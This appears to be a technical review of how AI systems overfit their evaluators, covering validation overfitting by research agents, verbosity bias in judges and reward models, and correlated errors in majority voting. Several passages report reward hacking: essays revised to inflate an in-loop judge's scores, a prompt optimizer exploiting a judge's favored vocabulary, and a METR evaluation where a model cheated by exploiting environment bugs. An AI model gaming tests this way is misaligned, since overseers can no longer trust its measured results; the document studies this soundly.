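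In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. The validation score came from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. Choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method.

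Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but the figure probably overstates it. Choosing by test score also favors programs that happened to do well on that test set, so some gap would appear even if the search had not overfitted the validation data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), later work by an overlapping team, points to noisy measurement as the main cause. The team ran agents based on Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions for up to 72 hours. In one version, the agents reported their own validation scores and could split the data differently each time. In the other, the system fixed the splits in advance, scored every program itself and showed the agent only the score. The system also used a separate part of the data to choose the final program. The table gives the agents' average percentile on the competition leaderboards.

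| Hours of search | Self-reported scores | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

Noise in the scores can stall a search. Suppose an agent tries 50 programs that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on a different random set of 100 examples. The highest score will be about 80%. A new program with a true accuracy of 75% then has only about a 10% chance of beating that score, so the agent will probably discard a real improvement.

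Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether agents were overfitting the fixed validation data. Test results kept improving whether the final program was chosen by the score used during the search or by its score on the separate data, with little difference between the two. If the agents had been overfitting, the first rule should eventually have given worse test results, and the second should have helped. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from fixed splits and how much from taking the scoring away from the agents. The researchers add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

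Newer agents also keep making real progress. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gave models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks. The models could make unlimited submissions and received a validation score for each. Average results on hidden tests improved throughout the 24 hours, although in one Fable 5.1 run the hidden-test score fell when the validation score reached a new best. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap between the two scores doesn't by itself prove overfitting, because the hidden test might be harder.

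Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for such robustness. They ran Claude Opus agents on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and found no overfitting when the agents saw only scores. The agents' strategies could usually be summarised in at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room for the quirks of a validation set. Fresh agents given such a summary and no validation data came within 5% of the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

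The team could still produce overfitting on purpose. They gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score whatever the consequences, and on several tasks they also made the validation data smaller or noisier. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

### Revising to please the same model

Pan, He and colleagues ran an early experiment on self-refinement with 23 personal essays from college applications, described in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). GPT-3.5 acted as a judge, grading and criticising each essay according to a rubric, and then as the author, rewriting it, five times in all. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. A separate copy of the judge also graded each version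 without seeing the earlier ones.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays much as people did, but not while it took part in the revisions. Grammar and punctuation were the only aspects in which both the human scores and the in-loop judge's scores kept rising.

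Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When the author and the judge both saw one round, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. Sharing the same history therefore seemed to matter more than its length, though with 23 essays per setting the test could have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human scores also rose in the later versions.

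A more recent case involves a loop that revises instructions instead of essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote the prompt of a system that finds defects and explains its findings. Wahi reports that the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. The paper traces the gain to vocabulary that the judge of those explanations favored. An overfitted prompt affects every later answer, rather than just one as an overfitted essay does, but people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

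Developers can also overfit the judge to a small sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

### Agents that can act on their test environment

In the loops above, the model learned about the evaluator mainly from scores and comments. An agent that runs programs and opens files may also be able to exploit faults in the software around the test. A good result can then come from a fault unrelated to how well the evaluator grades answers.

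METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows.

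The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised it to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The task suite also provides little evidence about such long tasks, because only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

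None of the three rules can recover what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success.

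METR believes that prompts and the wording of task instructions can also affect how often models cheat. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### A held-out evaluator, used once

If an agent can act on its environment, the evaluator has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Hambardzumyan's team and Bertran's team both ran the scoring outside the agent's workspace and returned only the result. This protects the scoring process, but repeated scores can still reveal the evaluator's quirks.

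The standard way to detect overfitting is a held-out evaluator, such as a set of tests or a group of human graders that has no role in the search and grades only the final answer. Bertran and colleagues use a standard bound that shows why it should be used only once. Suppose that the feedback a system gets from n validation questions can take at most M different forms, and that the questions are independent samples of the kind the system will later face. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score is then within

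√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the true average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies this to 1,000 questions, with δ = 0.05.

| Feedback during the search | M | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.3 |
| 50 yes-or-no results | 2^50 | 13.8 |
| 50 exact scores | 1,001^50 | 41.8 |

These worst cases show how quickly the guarantee weakens as a system learns more about its evaluator, though real agents usually do much better. If a developer sees a poor held-out result, goes back to revising and then reuses the same questions, those questions have become part of the search.

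A held-out evaluator with new questions can reveal that a system has adapted to the old ones, but it won't reveal a failure to meet a requirement that both sets of questions ignore. Holding out data also leaves less for training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues withheld 20% of the labelled data from training, using half for scoring during the search and half for the final choice. The second half improved the final choice very little, though it could still provide a more independent estimate of the result.

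If the answer is a strategy, a developer can also try to reproduce it from a short description. In the deliberate overfitting experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent a description of at most 128 tokens and no validation data. They flagged a checkpoint if the agent failed to come within 5% of the original validation result. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64. The method would not work for an essay, because its quality depends on details that a short description leaves out.

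### Less feedback, new tests and other judges

Another remedy is to give the agent less feedback in each round. Bertran and colleagues replaced the validation score with one bit indicating whether the new model beat the previous best. On held-out data from all eight datasets, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores.

With one-bit feedback, M depends mainly on how many improvements the system reports. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so after T submissions the j-th improvement can arise in at most

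(T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! (T − j)!)

ways. With 50 submissions, this is about 14 million for the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first and 4.7 for the seventh.

A search can still overfit with one bit of feedback per round if it runs for long enough. The system in the opening example needs only a signal of whether each changed answer raised the score. Limiting the number of reported improvements would stop it early. Ignoring gains of less than five points would too, but it would also hide small real gains. Coarse feedback suits agents that compare quite different training methods, but it is less suitable for debugging or editing, which require information about what went wrong.

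Rotating the tests means using new questions in each round, so that a revision fitted to one set gets no lasting advantage. Changing the tests can also add noise, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues found with data splits, and a lucky score on an easy set can then block better candidates for the rest of the search. To avoid this, the system should score both the current best candidate and its challenger on each new set, which doubles the scoring. Rotation still cannot remove a flaw that all the tests share.

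For essays and other work without tests, the developer can change the judge. Pan and colleagues' results suggest starting by removing the revision history from the judge's input, which adds no expense. But the separate copy of the judge that agreed with people didn't influence the revisions, and it might become less reliable if the author revised to raise its scores.

A judge from another model family may not share the author's blind spots, but Pan and colleagues did not test one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives reason for caution, although it studied training rather than revision at inference time. Over five rounds of training against a model's own judgement, the judge's score stayed near 0.9 while accuracy on held-out questions remained flat. After the first round, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before,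 including 117 that none of them had accepted. Judges from different families can share errors, so optimising against one judge can produce answers that also persuade others.

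## Verbosity bias in judges and reward models

Many judges and reward models score long answers too high. An evaluator has verbosity bias if it prefers the longer of two answers of equal quality. A preference for longer answers is not enough to show this bias, because the longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. If a user asks for three causes of a war, an answer that explains all three should score higher than one that explains only one, but explaining the same three causes twice should not raise the score further.

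A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a 100-word answer. The length of that reasoning can affect the score directly only if the software passes the whole transcript to the evaluator, not just the answer.

Early studies of language-model judges found that GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether length alone was responsible. When they had GPT-4 compare its own answer, pasted three times, with an ordinary answer, the repeated answer lost more often than it won. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. But when the researchers asked for thorough answers, GPT-4 preferred them to ordinary ones 65.8% of the time, and it preferred deliberately concise answers 16.0% of the time. Human graders gave similar results, 61.6%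 and 10.8%, so much of the judge's preference for longer answers matched a human preference for more information.

### Where the bias comes from

Reward models can learn the bias from the human choices used to train them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used human preference data from Anthropic. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a reward model based only on which answer was longer would match this rate by scoring the longer answer 0.32 points higher.

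The reward models relied on length more than the data justified. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B chose the longer answer about 65% of the time, and one built on Gemma2-9B did so 69% of the time. We calculated these rates from the models' accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where people preferred the shorter one. The models likely relied on length because it is often easier to detect than correctness.

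Length is also a useful clue to quality on average. Hu and colleagues estimated how much information GPT-4's answers contained and found that it rose with word count. They also gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The paper treats this as length bias, but human graders ranked the answers in the same order, so the test can't separate bias from a correct preference for detail.

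### How selection amplifies a mild bias

Suppose the scores and lengths of the candidate answers to a question are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The highest of N scores is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m grows slowly with N. The chosen answer is therefore on average ρm standard deviations longer than the average candidate.

| N | Lead of the highest score, m | Extra length if ρ = 0.1 | Extra length if ρ = 0.3 |
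|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.3 between length and score means length accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. But if the standard deviation of length is 80 words, best-of-256 returns answers that are on average 68 words longer than a single sample.

The loss of quality can be much smaller. If the rest of the score measures true quality, and quality is unrelated to length, the chosen answer keeps √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the quality gain from an unbiased evaluator, for every N. The harm from a mild bias of this kind is mostly the extra time it takes to read longer answers.

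Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, evaluated the answers selected at these same values of N. They scored fixed pools of candidates with the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, before and after editing it to rely less on length and other surface features. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the chosen answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length, and separately flagged needless verbosity. The table shows each figure before and after the edit.

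| Model writing the answers | N | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
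| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

The edit shortened the chosen answers by 10 to 17% with no loss in rated quality. Before the edit, answers grew only slightly between N = 16 and N = 256. This fits the normal example, where most of the lengthening happens before N = 16, but the figures have no N = 1 baseline to confirm that the same happened here. More than half the chosen answers were still verbose after the edit. Many candidates were probably already padded, and selection can only choose among the answers the model wrote.

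### Reward models with the opposite bias

Developers have trained newer reward models on data meant to remove the preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four of these and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. For each grade-school mathematics problem, they collected a wrong answer and a correct one, then had a model expand the correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171, and the expanded correct ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer has been expanded.

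All five reward models failed this test. The DeBERTa model ranked ordinary answers no better than chance, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. This can do more harm than padding because the user gets a wrong answer.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Fein and colleagues tested three newer Skywork reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, and found that scores rose slightly with length among candidate answers to the same instruction. Liu and colleagues tested another Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of chat answers in which people had preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted. The model agreed with them on only 22.9% of pairs. A correction that works for chat may therefore make selection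 worse in mathematics.

### Penalties and fitted curves

The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token. It requires no retraining, but it assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues found that their reward models' scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Suppose the bias adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bias at 100 tokens, but at 500 tokens the penalty is five points and the bias is still one. A 500-token answer therefore scores four points too low, so best-of-N will choose a short answer even when the question needs a long one. A smaller penalty would harm long answers less but leave much of the bias among short ones.

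Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the curve by training a small network to predict the score from length alone. It then trains the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions, and training alternates between the two. The table compares FiMi-RM with a length penalty and with ODIN, an earlier method that uses two outputs to separate length from quality. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for Gemma2-9B. The win rate is measured against a single answer from the same model, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length.

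| Reward model | Pairs where it picks the longer answer | Tokens in the answer chosen from 8 | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65% / 69% | 148 / 179 | 68.3% / 62.9% |
| Length penalty | 63% / 66% | 144 / 158 | 69.2% / 62.7% |
| ODIN | 63% / 63% | 115 / 168 | 71.4% / 63.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 57% / 54% | 125 / 123 | 72.6% / 66.7% |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rates, and it did not simply choose the shortest answers, since ODIN's were shorter with Qwen. The first column, calculated as before, is also a rough check for over-correction. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so 57% is about right and 54% may be slightly low. Accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer fell by 7 points with Qwen and 12 with Gemma. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of length as a shortcut, but acknowledge that people may have good reason to prefer detail.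 If so, reward models should not aim for zero correlation with length, because they would then undervalue thorough answers.

### Regression across questions

Regression can remove the effect of length from a trained reward model's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Zeyu Huang, Zihan Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how scores change with length across a collection of answers and subtracts the estimated effect. This can fail in best-of-N because the effect is estimated across many questions, while the candidates all answer the same one.

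Suppose one question needs answers of about 50 words and another needs about 500. Answers to the second happen to score 4.5 points higher, but among answers to the same question, length makes no difference to the score. A regression on all the answers together gives a slope of about 0.01 points per word. If the system subtracts 0.01 points per word from every score, a candidate loses one point relative to another that is 100 words shorter, so the system now favors the shortest candidate for both questions.

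Fein and colleagues observed this in practice. They had a small Llama model write 64 candidates for each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions and scored them with their five reward models. The regression cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all instructions, but among candidates for the same instruction, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The table compares the regression with an edit inside each reward model. The win rates are length-adjusted and measured against answers chosen by the original reward model.

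| Reward model | Correlation: original | After regression | After edit | Win rate: regression | Win rate: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

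With all three Skywork models, regression turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. A correlation of −0.228 between score and length would make the answer chosen from 64 candidates about half a standard deviation shorter than average, if both were normally distributed. On grade-school mathematics, regression instead strengthened the AllenAI model's preference for long answers, raising the correlation from +0.030 to +0.146, and best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

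A developer could avoid this error by subtracting each question's average score and length before fitting the regression. The slope would then describe how score changes with length among candidates for the same question. It would still include any credit the evaluator rightly gives for useful detail, and removing that credit would again favor answers that are too short.

### Edits inside the reward model

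A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and multiplies them by a list of weights, w, to get the score. Liu and colleagues estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature such as length increases, then change the weights to

w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

At λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with the signal for that feature. At λ = 1.5, it varies half as strongly as it did before the edit, but in the opposite direction. The method uses the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on held-out human preferences by at most two points. This favors strong edits, and in one combination of edits to a Skywork model, the λ for length was 1.5.

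The 1,000 chat pairs can't reveal such over-correction because the shorter answer is better in every pair. Combined edits raised average accuracy on them from 32.8% to 50.8% across five reward models, but always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. A useful test also needs pairs where the longer answer is better.

Fein and colleagues' edit removes the direction that separates long answers from short ones. For their mathematics test, they found this direction by comparing short and long versions of correct answers, so correctness did not vary. In best-of-64 on mathematics, the edit raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For AlpacaEval, they compared the two longest of 64 candidates with the two shortest, which may also differ in quality. The edit may therefore have removed useful information along with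 the bias, which could explain why the AllenAI model's win rate fell to 46.2%.

### Comparing answers of similar length

AlpacaEval originally reported how often a judge preferred a model's answers to fixed reference answers, so a model could raise its win rate by writing longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the effect of length. The adjusted win rates above use this version. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, each 200 words wide, and compared every answer with a reference in the same range.

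They tried both methods on GPT-4 with three different instructions. The table gives its win rate.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original references | Length-controlled | People, similar length | GPT-4 judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

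The length-controlled figures estimate what the judge would prefer if lengths were equal, so Hu and colleagues are unfair to criticize them for differing from people's choices in the first column. The human results at similar lengths are a better standard. The length-controlled rate is 5.6 points higher than those results for concise answers and 9.5 points lower for the fullest ones. A developer who tuned a system on that rate alone could end up with answers that are too short.

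Best-of-N can use the same idea by comparing only candidates of similar length, so that length has little effect on the choice. But the developer still has to decide which length suits the question, and a range that is too short will exclude every thorough answer. Each comparison also has fewer candidates: splitting 64 evenly into four ranges leaves 16 in each, which lowers the expected highest score from 2.34 to 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

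## Candidates and judges that make the same mistakes

Majority voting counts only final answers, so it isn't affected by an evaluator's bias toward long or oddly worded candidates. The result does depend on whether the candidates make the same mistakes. If the wrong candidates all give different answers, the right answer can win with a small share of the votes. But if enough of them agree on one wrong answer to outnumber the right one, sampling more candidates makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Judges that vote on whether to accept an answer can also fail this way when they make the same mistakes.

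### Independent samples, correlated errors

Candidates drawn separately from one prompt are independent given the question. If we know how often the model gets the question right, seeing one candidate fail doesn't change the probability that the next one will. But we usually don't know that rate, so a wrong candidate is evidence that the model tends to get the question wrong, and the next candidate is more likely to be wrong too. Errors therefore correlate across a set of questions even though no candidate influences another.

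Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity, and measured each error in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because a model tended to misjudge a given quantity by about the same amount every time. After they subtracted the model's average error on each question in that run, the remaining errors of two samples were nearly uncorrelated (−0.010 to +0.032). Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been centred on the true values, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

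Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over many independent samples is right only about 50% of the time, because it gets nearly every question in the first half right and nearly every question in the second half wrong.

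| Candidates | Vote right on easy half | Vote right on misleading half | Vote right overall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 54.9% | 98.0% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 50.9% | almost 100% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 100% |

The vote gains at most ten points on the easy half of the questions and loses up to thirty on the other half. Taking a single sample would work better, even though nearly every question has a correct candidate in the pool by N = 9.

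### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound on the chance that the majority is wrong:

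e^(−2N(p − ½)²).

If voters are independent and each is right with probability p = 0.6, 231 of them are enough to guarantee that the majority is right at least 99% of the time. If p is below one half, the same bound limits the chance that the majority is right, so a large vote is almost always wrong.

Some of these premises can be relaxed, but independence is much harder to do without. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that independent voters can differ in how likely they are to be right, as long as the average probability is above one half and some mild conditions hold.

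Which premise fails in the example depends on how we group the questions. Across all the questions, each candidate is right 60% of the time, but the votes are not independent. Within a single question, the votes are independent, but p is only 0.3 on half the questions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe the same difficulty for groups in general. If we hold fixed the causes that voters share, independence becomes plausible again, but the voters' competence then varies with the situation and can fall below one half. With two possible answers, the accuracy of a very large vote is the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time.

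When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any other to win a vote among samples. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer will almost certainly win a large vote. If one wrong answer gets 40%, that answer will almost certainly win instead.

In practice, models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models and only a few options per question, some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

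### What the effective sample size measures

The effective sample size is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as N correlated ones. Let p be the chance that a vote is right and r the average correlation between the errors of two votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of votes that are right as

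p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

With M independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives an example in which eight votes with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more votes can't raise that equivalent number above 1/r, or 3.3.

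The formula matches variance and doesn't directly measure accuracy. In the two-answer example, r is 0.375, which is the variance of p over the questions (0.09) divided by 0.6 × 0.4. A second model that is never right on 20% of questions and is right 75% of the time on the other 80% also averages 60% and has an r of 0.375, so the two models have the same effective sample size at every N. But a very large vote is right on 80% of questions with the second model and 50% with the first. To find out whether voting helps, a developer needs to take several samples on each of many questions with known answers and measure how often the right answer is the most common one.

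A more elaborate model predicts accuracy by assuming how the shared errors are distributed. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suppose that a hidden score lies behind each vote, and that part of this score is common to all the voters. If both parts follow a bell curve, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

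where ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, unlimited voters would cut the error from 20% to about 14%. For any p above one half, this model predicts that a very large vote beats a single voter, so it cannot describe the decline in the two-answer example. The correlation between hidden scores is also higher than the correlation between the votes themselves, so ρ should not be used as r in the effective sample size.

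### When the right answer is missing

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, examined majority voting in three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. With 16 samples, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32 to 56%), so even a perfect selector could not have corrected the rest.

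The developer can try to get such answers from another source, but that source has to be right where the first one is wrong. Suppose half the votes in the two-answer example come from a second method that is right 80% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 25% on the misleading half. Then 85% of the combined votes are right on the easy half and 27.5% on the misleading half, so a very large vote still scores 50%. If the second method is instead right 40% of the time on the easy half and 75% on the misleading half, its average accuracy is 57.5%, below the first method's 60%. But the combined votes are now 65% right on the easy half and 52.5% right on the misleading half, so a large enough vote would always be right. Adding a weaker method can therefore help, but only if it changes which questions the votes get wrong.

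### Temperature and prompts

The easiest way to vary candidates is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Another is to vary the instructions between attempts. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems to solve in five hours on a single graphics processor. The open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1.0 and could run Python code as it worked. A weighted vote then decided the answer. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

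Nitarach then divided the attempts among four prompts. One was the original, and the others told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards, or to classify the problem first. Three mixes of these prompts, run once each, scored 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more diversity worsened performance, but all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. The runs show no detectable effect, though they could have missed a true change of one problem in either direction.

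The mixes didn't help partly because they replaced good attempts with weaker ones. When all eight attempts used a single new prompt, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. Nitarach also argues that a temperature of 1.0 had already made the attempts differ as much as they usefully could. One run tested this with an even mix at temperature 0.5, where prompts had more room to add variety. It scored 36, while the original prompt scored 38 at that temperature. These scores again come from single runs.

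Another argument in the paper is mistaken. It estimates the correlation between attempts separately for each problem and, because every estimate is negative, concludes that the prompts had no correlation left to remove. But when some of the N attempts at a problem are right and some are wrong, the formula gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the model does, which is −0.143 for N = 8. The correlation that limits voting can only be measured across problems. The different prompts may well have failed because problems that misled the model under one prompt also misled it under the others, but the study did not measure this.

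Fortuna and Bertalanič also found little benefit. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 changed the error of a team's combined estimate by at most about 1%. Giving each agent a different prompt reduced the error slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Such changes seem mostly to alter how the reasoning is worded. They take little compute, but a prompt that makes each sample less accurate can do more harm than good.

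### Panels of different models

Using different models should do more to avoid shared mistakes, since their weights and training differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. For the first three datasets, the correct label is the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

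| Dataset | Effective votes out of 9 | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the best judge, because Kohli chose that judge using its results on the same items. A developer without labelled examples would not know which judge to pick. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

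Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Nine independent judges of this accuracy would almost never all choose the same wrong label.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0%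 to 72.2%, because weighting can't add information that is missing from the votes.

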